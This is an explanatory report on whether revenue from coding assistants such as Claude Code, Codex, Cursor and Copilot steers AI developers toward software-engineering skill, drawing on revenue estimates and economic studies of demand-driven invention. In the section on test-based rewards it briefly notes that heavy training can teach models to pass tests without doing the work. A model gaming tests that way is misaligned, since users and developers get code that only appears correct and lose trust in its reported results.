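# Coding assistant revenue as market pull on AI software-engineering capability

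## What coding assistants are and what market pull would mean

A coding assistant is a product that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help write or change software. Some finish the line a programmer is typing, while others take a bug report and produce a fix. Coding assistants have become among the largest commercial uses of language models.

Companies that build language models have to choose which abilities to train for. If programmers and their employers pay well for coding assistants, these companies may put more effort into software skill than they otherwise would. Much of AI research is software work, so the same effort may also produce models that can help build their successors.

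### From line completion to coding agents

GitHub Copilot was the first widely used coding assistant. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, opened a technical preview in June 2021. GitHub (2021) said Copilot used the code already on the programmer's screen to suggest whole lines or entire functions. It ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on data with a much higher concentration of public source code than the data for its general model, GPT-3. More than 1.2 million people had joined the preview by the time GitHub (2022) opened Copilot to all programmers on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month or $100 a year. In a companion announcement, GitHub (2022) reported that in files where programmers had switched it on, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python.

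Copilot was an add-on to editors that programmers already used. Anysphere, a startup founded by four MIT students in 2022, instead released a whole code editor, Cursor, in 2023. Like Copilot, Cursor first attracted users with code completion, which they accepted with the tab key. Later versions let the model search a whole codebase, edit several files and run commands. *The third era of AI software development*, a February 2026 post by Anysphere's chief executive, Michael Truell, reports that Cursor had about 2.5 times as many tab-completion users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as tab users less than a year later. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product kept its agent harness, the software that gives the model files and carries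 out its commands. Nearly all the evidence about Cursor predates the new name.

A coding agent carries out a whole task itself: it reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and corrects its own errors. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, as a limited research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. It works from the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports that in early testing the agent finished some tasks in a single pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI released a terminal agent, Codex CLI, in April 2025, and a month later a cloud agent called Codex, which is different from its 2021 model of the same name. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a service that gives each task its own sealed-off computer with a copy of the customer's code, works for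 one to thirty minutes, and returns the changes along with the test output. By February 2026 Cursor's cloud agents were working for hours at a time and producing 35% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that the company merged into its own software.

An agent needs a much more capable model than line completion does. Software-engineering capability here means the ability to build, change, test and debug real software, beyond writing short functions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark based on the work of Cursor's own engineers. An engineer complained, in a couple of lines, that a job was reporting failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The model had to compare the source code with the production logs, ignore unrelated warnings in the logs, and work out that a build tool had mistranslated one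 construct of the language. The median task in that benchmark changes 181 lines of code, from a description of only 390 characters.

### How AI developers train a model, and why code suits the method

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and code, predicting each next token (a word or part of one). The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token more likely. A pretrained model has learned a lot about programming languages and how people use them, but it has had no practice at completing tasks.

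In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices by attempting tasks, and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Each task comes as a training environment, which consists of a problem, the tools for working on it and a rule for scoring the result. A common method has the model try the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and three of them work. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. The training program makes the steps that led to the successes more likely and those that led to the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from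 the task. AI developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that a model can solve some of the time.

Cursor trained its model Composer 2 on code in both stages. The company started with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. To test whether the extra pretraining helped the reinforcement learning, the Cursor Research Team gave versions of a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each through an identical run of reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after pretraining, the higher it scored after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps.

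Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Some argue that it mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already have reached by luck. If so, the average score should rise while the chance of at least one success in many tries stays flat. For Composer 2, both rose, on tasks held back from training as well as on the company's benchmark. This is evidence that the training widened the range of problems the model could solve, though it comes from only one company's model.

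Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's output. Code has an advantage over most other work because a program can compute the score, called a verifiable reward, without a person reading the output. Legal memos and business plans, for example, have no equivalent of a test file. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists typical sources for the reward: whether code compiles, what happens when it runs, and how much of it the tests exercise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a half-page example that saves the model's code and a file of tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or the run takes longer than three seconds.

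Programmers have also left a vast stock of material for such tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team turns old GitHub pull requests into training environments for Alibaba's Qwen models. An automated pipeline takes a change that fixed a reported problem and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It restores the software to its state before the fix and packages it to run anywhere. It then checks that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model gets the problem report and the broken software, and the tests determine its reward.

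But tests capture only part of what people want from software. The Qwen Team found tasks with instructions too short to act on, and tests that checked something other than the task described. Heavy training can also teach models to pass tests without doing the work. To judge the look and feel of a web page, the team had to replace tests with a list of criteria and an automated judge that clicks through the page in a browser. Human experts would judge more faithfully, but there are too few of them to score training at this scale.

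### Market pull and technology push

Economists have long argued over what sets the direction of invention. In the technology-push account, which prevailed from the 1950s to the mid-1960s, scientific and technical advances determine what gets built, and a market follows. In the later market-pull account, firms direct their research toward what customers want. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) explains that firms invest more in inventing when they expect more demand for a new technology, because a successful invention promises a larger payoff.

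Since the 1980s, most scholars of innovation have treated push and pull as complementary. Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona (2012), in *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, reviewed the most influential articles on the subject and concluded that a firm's competences let it match technology with demand and profit from both. How much push and pull each matter has to be measured, and studies do not always find evidence of pull. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, traced sales and patent citations among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found support for push but not for pull. Those industries are very different from language models, so the result is only a reason not to assume that pull must operate.

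For coding assistants, market pull means the effect of customer demand on which capabilities AI developers invest in. A rival explanation, technology push, is that developers trained models on code because tests made it easy to train on, and the products came afterwards. A third possibility is that developers wanted models that could automate AI research and would have pursued coding skill even without paying programmers. All three explanations predict that coding models will improve as sales grow, so seeing both rise together doesn't distinguish between them. The order of events and companies' responses to changes in demand are more informative.

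### The claim in four links

The claim that coding revenue drives AI research ability is really a chain:

1. Customers pay for coding.
2. Their payments shift AI developers' training effort toward software.
3. That effort raises models' software-engineering capability.
4. Software-engineering capability helps with AI research.

Each link can hold while the next one fails.

Evidence for the opening link usually comes as run-rate revenue, which companies typically calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026). When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, that meant sales of roughly $210 million a month, not $2.5 billion already earned. The link could fail if the money came from experiments and unmonitored spending rather than a lasting willingness to pay. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's story,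 reported by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for its employees. That month's spending alone would add $6 billion to run-rate revenue.

It is harder to observe whether payment shifts training effort, since AI developers publish little about how they divide it. They occasionally give a hint, as when Anthropic wrote at the launch of Claude Code that it had optimised its new model somewhat less for mathematics and programming competitions and more for tasks that reflect how businesses use language models. But a market can grow without changing the direction of invention. In wind power, the case Nemet studied, filings of the most important patents, judged by later citations, fell steeply just as demand grew into a multi-billion-dollar market. One reason was that the industry had quickly settled on a single turbine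 design, which left less room to sell anything radically different. AI developers could likewise spend their coding income on sales staff and cheaper computing and train their models much as before.

More training effort might raise scores more than skill. A program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests didn't cover. To address this, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on a program verifier, a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification for all possible inputs, and gives partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds. This reward did better than every other training signal in the comparison, including plain pass or fail. On repair tasks the agent had not trained on, the share it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives careful debugging the same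 score as clumsy debugging that happens to succeed. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supplements the tests by having the model compare its own attempts, which brought consistent gains. Test-based training therefore leaves some skill undeveloped, but both results suggest that better scoring can recover part of it.

The last link depends on what AI research consists of. A large part is engineering: writing the code that trains and tests models, running experiments, and maintaining computing infrastructure. Another part is research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing. Coding agents clearly do some of the engineering. The Cursor Research Team observed that programmers increasingly have agents monitor experiments and analyse data, and Anthropic was already using Claude Code to build Claude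 when it released the preview. The early uses were modest, though. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that its engineers most often gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests.

Training on code might improve research judgement only slightly, because the value of a research question may take months to become clear and a script cannot check it. The link would fail, or hold only weakly, if judgement limits the pace of research. Suppose engineering fills 60% of a project's time and judgement the other 40%. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, the project still takes 46% as long as before, so it is a little more than twice as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the project would be only two and a half times as fast.

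## How much money coding assistants earn

Coding assistants bring in billions of dollars a year, but the companies that sell them rarely publish exact amounts. Anthropic last published a figure for Claude Code in February 2026, when its run-rate was $2.5 billion. In November 2026, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together had reached $24 billion. Most other figures are press reports or outside estimates.

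### Claude Code and Codex

The earliest revenue estimate for Claude Code comes from *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, Asplund's analysis for Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. IndiaNIC, a software company, relays a January 2026 WIRED report on the product's share of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic published the February 2026 figures in its announcement of a funding round.

| Date | Claude Code run-rate | Anthropic run-rate | Claude Code's share | Source |
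|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | 8% | Outside estimate by Asplund |
| End of 2025 | about $1.1 billion | about $9 billion | about 12% | Share from WIRED, via IndiaNIC; total from the company |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% | Company statement by Anthropic |

The dollar amount for the end of 2025 is 12% of $9 billion. It fits Anthropic's statement in February that Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year. If these figures are right, Claude Code's share of the company's revenue also more than doubled in about seven months.

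Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, about twice its actual revenue for the year, because the company was growing so fast. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's filings, gives the year's revenue as $4.6 billion. Still, the company's run-rate announcements look accurate for their dates. Willison (2026) lists run-rates of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Anthropic later reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year.

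Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gave investors their first detailed look at the company's accounts on 26 October 2026, but it left out revenue by product. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no such figures in the later amendments either, so it used Menlo's estimate of $24 billion to gauge Claude Code's revenue. That estimate comes from an investor in Anthropic and doesn't separate Claude Code from Codex, though FutureSearch notes that surveys of programmers put Claude Code well ahead. If Claude Code earned between half and all of the $24 billion, its run-rate had grown to between five and ten times the February figure.

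Higher prices may account for some of that growth. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that both companies released new models at higher prices in April 2026 and moved large customers off steep discounts. A customer who did as much coding as before could therefore have paid more.

Codex's own revenue is harder to estimate. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a 2026 post that uses data from the cost-tracking company CostHawk, repeats OpenAI's figure of 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026. That figure is hard to convert into revenue because OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT subscriptions. If someone pays $20 a month and uses both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI would need some rule to decide how much of that counts as coding revenue.

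### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Press reports put Cursor's revenue run-rate at about $100 million in early 2025, $2 billion in February 2026 and about $4 billion by June 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought the company. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO* gives a lower figure, over $3 billion, without a precise date. The post also includes usage data that show less Cursor activity than either figure would suggest. Cursor accounts for very little of the activity that CostHawk tracks and is a distant third in data from Ramp, which provides business payment cards. Both samples cover only those firms' own customers, so they are weak evidence about the whole market, but they suggest that Cursor's income depends on different customers from those who spend most on Claude Code.

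Microsoft does not report GitHub Copilot's revenue separately. On its July 2024 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. In January 2026, he said Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers. At the original individual price of $10 a month, they would bring in about $560 million a year. Business plans cost more, so the true figure was probably higher. Still, Copilot seems to have earned much less than Claude Code or Cursor by then, despite its long head start.

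### How the same money gets counted twice

Cursor and Copilot offer customers a choice of models from several developers and pay those developers for usage. If a programmer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor spends $12 of it on Anthropic's models, Cursor records $20 of revenue and Anthropic records $12. Adding the two gives $32, although the programmer spent only $20.

Adding Cursor's revenue to Claude Code's doesn't count any money twice, because Claude Code's revenue doesn't include what Cursor pays Anthropic. For February 2026, Claude Code's $2.5 billion, Cursor's $2 billion and the rough figure for Copilot add up to about $5 billion. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's total, or to an estimate of everything Anthropic earns from coding, would count Cursor's payments to Anthropic twice.

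Customers' total payments show how much they value coding assistants, but market pull on a model developer depends more on the money that reaches it, whether through its own product or another company's. Less of Cursor's revenue reaches Anthropic and OpenAI when customers choose Cursor's own model, Composer.

Sales through cloud companies create a similar problem for comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, which appear to count them differently. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites the prospectus as showing that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic lists its fees to such partners among its sales and marketing costs, which suggests that it counts the customer's full payment as revenue. OpenAI counts only its own portion when Microsoft resells its models. Sacra's *SOTA model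 nightclub hype cycle* estimates OpenAI's run-rate in February 2026 at $25 billion by OpenAI's method, or about $35 billion if it counted customers' full payments. Coding revenue of $5 billion, for example, would be 20% of the smaller total but 14% of the larger.

### Whether Claude Code earns half of Anthropic's revenue

AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue at 50% to 60%, far above February's 18%, but attributes the figure only to "the reporting through the spring". Anthropic's total run-rate reached $47 billion in May, so that share would mean $24 billion to $28 billion for Claude Code, about ten times as much as in February. Six months later, Menlo's estimate for Claude Code and Codex together was no higher than $24 billion.

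Growth after February cannot explain the gap, because the rest of Anthropic grew too. Sacra estimates that the company's run-rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. If Claude Code earned all of Menlo's $24 billion and Codex earned nothing, Claude Code would make up 30% of that run-rate. If it earned two-thirds, it would make up 20%, barely more than in February. Menlo and Sacra may count Claude Code's revenue differently, but their figures would have to be badly wrong for it to make up half of Anthropic's revenue.

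The claim that Claude Code generates over half of Anthropic's revenue may have spread partly through a misreading. In its February announcement, Anthropic also said that enterprise use had grown to over half of Claude Code's revenue, which is easy to reverse by mistake. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that Claude Code and enterprise customers together generate more than half of the company's revenue, which is easy to misquote as a figure for Claude Code alone. MindStudio, a software vendor, makes an error in the other direction by dividing Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February by Anthropic's later total of $30 billion, which gives 8%.

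It is more plausible that coding as a whole brings in about half of Anthropic's revenue, since Claude Code is only one way to code with Claude. Programmers also paste code into the ordinary chat product. Companies' own tools, as well as Cursor and Copilot, use Anthropic's models through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

Anthropic examined samples of this traffic for the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. Coding was the largest use of both the chat product, at about 36% of conversations, and the API, at 44% of traffic. Applying those shares to the 82% of revenue that did not come from Claude Code in February 2026 gives another 30% to 36% of revenue. Adding Claude Code's 18% would bring coding to roughly 48% to 54% of the total.

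This calculation is rough. The usage samples were several months older than the revenue figures, and Anthropic counted requests, which can differ greatly in price. Some of the API traffic may also have come from Claude Code, in which case it is counted twice. But the calculation shows how coding could account for half of Anthropic's revenue while Claude Code accounts for less than a fifth.

Claude Code also earns revenue from work other than coding. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while users turned more to running software, analysing data and writing documents that contain no code. Anthropic then built Claude Cowork, a separate agent for office work, and released a preview in January 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as writing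 that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". As agents spread to other kinds of work, revenue by product becomes a less reliable measure of revenue from coding.

### How much coding is in the usage data

In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many developers, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who build software, so coding is probably a smaller part of AI use elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest in the result because it has invested in both OpenRouter and Cursor.

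Token counts can also be a poor measure of revenue. Sacra points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in one week of August 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra adds that OpenRouter warns against reading tokens as spending. Prices vary widely even within one company. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Coding agents also inflate token counts by sending a model the same files many times during a task.

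Many articles about the coding market cite Menlo Ventures' surveys of how companies use AI. For its November 2025 survey, described in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Menlo questioned 495 people who make technology decisions at American companies. It concluded that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models and 54% of the coding category. MindStudio cites Menlo for the claim that coding makes up 51% of companies' use of generative AI. AllMind calls the November study "a survey by an interested party", since Menlo profits if other investors believe that Anthropic leads a large market. Menlo's results agree in direction with OpenRouter's data but are not strong independent support for it.

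In February 2026 Anthropic cited an outside analysis in which Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, double its share a month earlier. Many of these commits come from hobby projects, and the analysis left out the private code of most paying companies, so the figure is better evidence of how fast people adopted Claude Code than of how much they paid for it.

### What coders and other users spend

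Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that $17 billion of that, more than half, came in the third quarter. Usage charges brought in 79% of the nine-month revenue and subscriptions the other 21%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code through both subscriptions and usage charges, so the split between the two does not separate coding revenue from chat revenue. An individual programmer can use it with a Pro subscription at $20 a month or a Max subscription at $100 or $200, while a large company pays a small fee per employee plus a charge for each token. Usage charges also cover customer-service bots and every other product that businesses build on Claude.

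The prospectus does contain one comparison of spending with and without Claude Code, for Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, in the third quarter of 2026. Users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. Among those who did, the top 5% spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month. The website Amplifying, which reports the comparison this way, notes that it sets heavy spenders against an average.

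Other accounts lose that distinction. The summary at the top of the article in 华尔街见闻 says that Claude Code users spend 20 times as much as ordinary users, although the article later limits this to the top 5%. Rijo describes the lower-spending group as "non-coding" users, but that group also includes people who ask the chat product for help with code and never open Claude Code.

The comparison is compatible with a much smaller gap between typical users. If five out of 100 Claude Code users spend $1,500 each and the other 95 spend $75 each, the average is about $146, twice the average for users without Claude Code. Anthropic did not publish what the other 95% spend, so the real average could be well above or somewhat below that. In this example, the five heaviest users account for just over half of the spending, so a small number of programmers could generate a large part of the revenue from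 coding.

Coding agents can run up such bills because they use so many tokens. An agent calls the model at every step of a task, often resending much of the earlier work. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent that reads 250 million tokens and writes 25 million in a month costs $1,500, before discounts for repeated input. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would use about $11 worth of tokens a month.

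Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large business customers. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, accounting for 74% of revenue. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, so they can't be used to determine how much businesses spend on software work.

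Coding may also bring in customers who later pay for other things. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic says its growth tends to start with software developers and other professionals, who adopt Claude and then persuade their employers to buy it. Colleagues trust developers' opinions of technical tools, so winning developers over helps Anthropic sell to the rest of the organisation. If that account is right, some of the income from lawyers and accountants depends on Claude being good at code, and Anthropic has a reason to value coding skill beyond what coding itself earns.

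### Coding compared with chat subscriptions

The other large source of income for AI developers is chatbot subscriptions, and ChatGPT has by far the most subscribers. In February 2026, it had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying consumer subscribers, according to OpenAI figures cited by Willison. At $10 to $20 a month, those subscribers would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot together had a run-rate of about $5 billion at the time, so chat subscriptions were probably still the larger business, unless Codex and coding through the API made up the difference.

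By November, Claude Code and Codex may have overtaken ChatGPT subscriptions in revenue. Menlo estimated the two coding agents' revenue at $24 billion. To match that, OpenAI would need 100 million ChatGPT subscribers at $20 a month, twice as many as it had in February. ChatGPT grew to more than 1 billion weekly users by August, so its subscription income has presumably risen too. But the coding agents reached their estimated revenue with far fewer customers. Codex had 5 million weekly users in June, about one for every 200 people who used ChatGPT.

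Anthropic depends much less on consumers than OpenAI does. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude each week in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. It put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's business. Subscriptions bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue, but they include company plans and individuals who subscribe mainly to use Claude Code, so consumer chat must bring in about a fifth of revenue at most. At OpenAI, 50 million subscribers paying $10 to $20 a month would have supplied between a quarter and a half of Sacra's estimated $25 billion run-rate in February. Anthropic therefore has more to lose than OpenAI if programmers move to a competitor.

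## How the size of a market could shape what models are trained to do

Coding revenue can affect what models learn only if AI developers direct their research toward larger markets. Economists have looked for this tendency in railways, factories and medicines. In each case, the effect of market size on invention is hard to isolate because a successful invention also enlarges its market.

### Patents that followed investment

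The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case that invention follows demand. One chapter of his 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, is titled "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market".

Schmookler had begun with the American railways, comparing about a century of railway patents with the industry's investment and share prices in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962). All three rose and fell together in waves that mostly lasted between 13 and 23 years. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment. Since the Patent Office took up to two years to grant a patent, the inventing probably happened at about the same time as the investing.

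Schmookler found little support for the idea that inventions caused the investment by requiring railways to buy new equipment. If each wave of invention had set off the next wave of investment, investment should have peaked in the 1920s, not around 1910. He also dated about 250 important railway inventions to check whether a few major ones had started each wave. Even when he settled doubtful dates in favour of that idea, the important inventions did not consistently come first. He made an exception for the fundamental inventions that established the industry, which had to come before any investment in it.

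Schmookler's explanation was that an improvement costs the same to invent however large the market is, while the payoff grows with sales. An improvement that wins a company another 1% of the market brings in $10 million if the market is worth $1 billion, but $1 million if it is worth $100 million. Many companies also set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales, so their research spending rises with sales. But Schmookler could not rule out that invention and investment both responded to the same outside conditions.

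In the 1966 book, Schmookler compared industries by counting patents on machinery and other equipment according to the industry that would use them, whoever had invented them (Scherer 1982, *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*). Across as many as 23 industries, investment explained 85% to 92% of the variation in patents. An industry that invested 10% more had about 10% more patents aimed at its needs.

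Scherer repeated the test on a much broader sample of 245 manufacturing industries, using more than 15,000 patents from 443 American corporations, and found that demand still mattered, but less than Schmookler had found. Investment explained 54% of the variation in equipment patents, and 10% more investment went with only about 7% more patents. Demand explained less than 20% of the variation in patents on industrial materials.

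### Demand and feasibility

Some inventions are also easier to make than others. Scherer grouped the inventing industries by their technology, such as electronics, organic chemicals or metalworking. An industry's own sales explained 24% of the variation in how many patents it produced, and 81% when he allowed the relationship to differ between technologies. Electronics and organic chemicals produced several times as many patents for each extra dollar of sales as mostly mechanical industries, while industries such as sugar refining and weaving produced fewer.

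In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) argued that economists had often failed to separate demand from other influences such as feasibility. They reviewed studies of individual firms that named demand as the dominant force in innovation and concluded that most defined it far too broadly. In economics, demand means how much customers would buy at each price. Sales depend on demand, but also on what sellers can make and how cheaply. If a technical advance halves the price of a machine and sales double, demand may not have changed, but a researcher who measures it by sales will conclude that it has grown.

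Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that some researchers had picked cases because they had succeeded. Almost every successful product has customers who wanted it, so a study of successes will find demand in almost every case and miss the products that people wanted but nobody could build. They concluded that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient. Chidamber and Kon reviewed the research again in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (1993) and still found the evidence on push and pull inconclusive.

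The objection applies to coding assistants. Many companies would presumably have paid for a competent coding agent in 2015 if anyone had been able to build one. Revenue grew later, as models improved, so it partly measures what had become feasible.

### New drugs for an ageing population

Demand can affect the direction of research as well as its amount. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, models an economy in which inventors choose which factor of production, such as skilled or unskilled labour, their technology will work with. The market size effect favours the abundant factor, because more people can use the invention. The price effect favours the scarce factor, because the goods it produces sell for more. The easier it is to replace one factor with the other, the weaker the price effect is relative to the market size effect.

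Both effects could apply to programming. Programmers are a small market by headcount, but their work is expensive, so a tool that speeds it up can sell for a high price.

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) measures the market size effect using drug markets that grew because the American population was ageing, not because the drugs had improved. Young people use the most antibiotics, for example, while people between 30 and 60 use the most antivirals. The potential market for antivirals therefore grew as the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age.

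Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and calculated each category's potential market in five-year steps from 1970 to 2000. For each age group, they multiplied the share of income spent on the category by the group's total income, then added up the results. They took the spending shares from surveys in the late 1990s and held them constant, so that only changes in the population and its income could alter the result. A popular new drug therefore could not enlarge its category's calculated market by attracting more spending.

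A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual drug use also grew by about 4%, so new drugs rose roughly in proportion to use. Acemoglu and Linn checked whether the estimate made commercial sense. Each category had about ten non-generic approvals every five years, so a 2.5% larger market would attract about one more. That extra demand was worth roughly $1.5 billion over the life of a typical drug, compared with about $800 million to develop one.

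Accounting for deaths from the diseases concerned, federal research funding or earlier trends in approvals barely changed the estimate. Allowing each of 16 major drug classes its own steady trend left the estimate fairly similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, because ageing is itself a slow, steady change.

The size of the American drug market had no clear effect on patents, which companies usually file before clinical trials. One explanation Acemoglu and Linn consider is that companies respond to profit more in the later stages of research. If AI developers behave the same way, customer demand would affect the final stages of training more than basic research on new methods.

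The estimate of about 4% also describes how research shifts between categories, and total research may respond quite differently. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes that affected all drugs at once, the estimate fell to 0.2%. Other conditions also changed over those decades, so the lower estimate doesn't cleanly measure how total research responds. Still, the drop leaves open the possibility that demand mostly moves research from one purpose to another.

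### An illustrative model of a training budget

A simple model shows how customers' demand could combine with an AI developer's other reasons to train for code. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any company. The developer divides a fixed budget among several skills. For each skill i:

- x_i is the effort the developer spends on it.
- A_i is how readily the skill responds to training.
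- M_i is what each unit of the skill is worth to customers.
- V_i is what each unit is worth to the developer's own research.

The resulting skill is A_i · x_i^b, where b is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of effort adds less skill than the one before. The total value of the skill is (M_i + V_i) · A_i · x_i^b.

The term for the developer's own use has a precedent in manufacturing. Scherer found that about 75% of the equipment patents with specific uses in manufacturing covered processes that the inventing company used itself. A manufacturer can gain from improving its own production line without selling the improvement to anyone.

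The developer gets the most value when the last unit of effort adds the same amount to every skill. If it added more to coding than to writing, for example, the developer could gain by moving some effort from writing to coding. The last unit spent on skill i adds b · (M_i + V_i) · A_i · x_i^(b−1). Setting these amounts equal across skills gives the best split:

x_i is proportional to [(M_i + V_i) · A_i]^(1/(1−b))

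Suppose b is 0.5, which makes the exponent 2, and the developer has 100 units of effort to divide between coding and writing. If the two skills are identical in every respect, each gets 50 units. If the total worth of coding then doubles, coding should get 2² = 4 times as much effort as writing, or 80 units against 20.

Because returns diminish, skill changes less than effort does. The 60% increase in effort raises coding skill by only 26%, and writing skill ends up 37% lower than under the equal split. A growing budget can prevent this decline in writing skill. With 250 units, the developer could spend 200 on coding and still spend 50 on writing. Other skills may therefore keep improving even while most of the new money goes to coding.

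The size of the shift depends on how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the worth of coding raises its share to 70% if b is 0.2 and to 97% if b is 0.8. The shift also depends on how much of coding's worth comes from customers. If half comes from customers and half from the developer's own research, doubling customers' demand raises the total worth by only 50%. With b at 0.5, coding's share then rises to 69% instead of 80%.

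### Telling the causes apart

The formula combines demand, own use and ease of training into one product, (M_i + V_i) · A_i, so an outsider who sees a developer spend most of its effort on code can't tell which of the three is responsible. The table shows three ways code could reach the same 80% share of effort. In each case, b is 0.5, and writing has a customer value of 1, an ease of training of 1 and no value to the developer's own research.

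| Reason for the tilt toward code | Customer demand (M) | Own use (V) | Ease of training (A) | Code's share | Code's share if customer demand for it halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay more for code | 2 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Code helps the developer's own research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 69% |
| Code is easier to train | 1 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 50% |

A fall in customer demand has less effect on a developer that also wants coding skill for its own use. But the effect is the same whether coding gets extra effort because customers pay more for it or because it is easy to train, since ease of training multiplies the value of a skill but cannot create it. If coding is easy to train, each dollar of demand attracts more effort, so this technology push can strengthen market pull as well as compete with it as an explanation.

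In Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research, the number of new drugs similarly depends on market size multiplied by the productivity of research. They note that differences in productivity could be the main influence and call this "an empirical question". They could investigate it because they had 33 drug categories whose markets changed at different times for known reasons.

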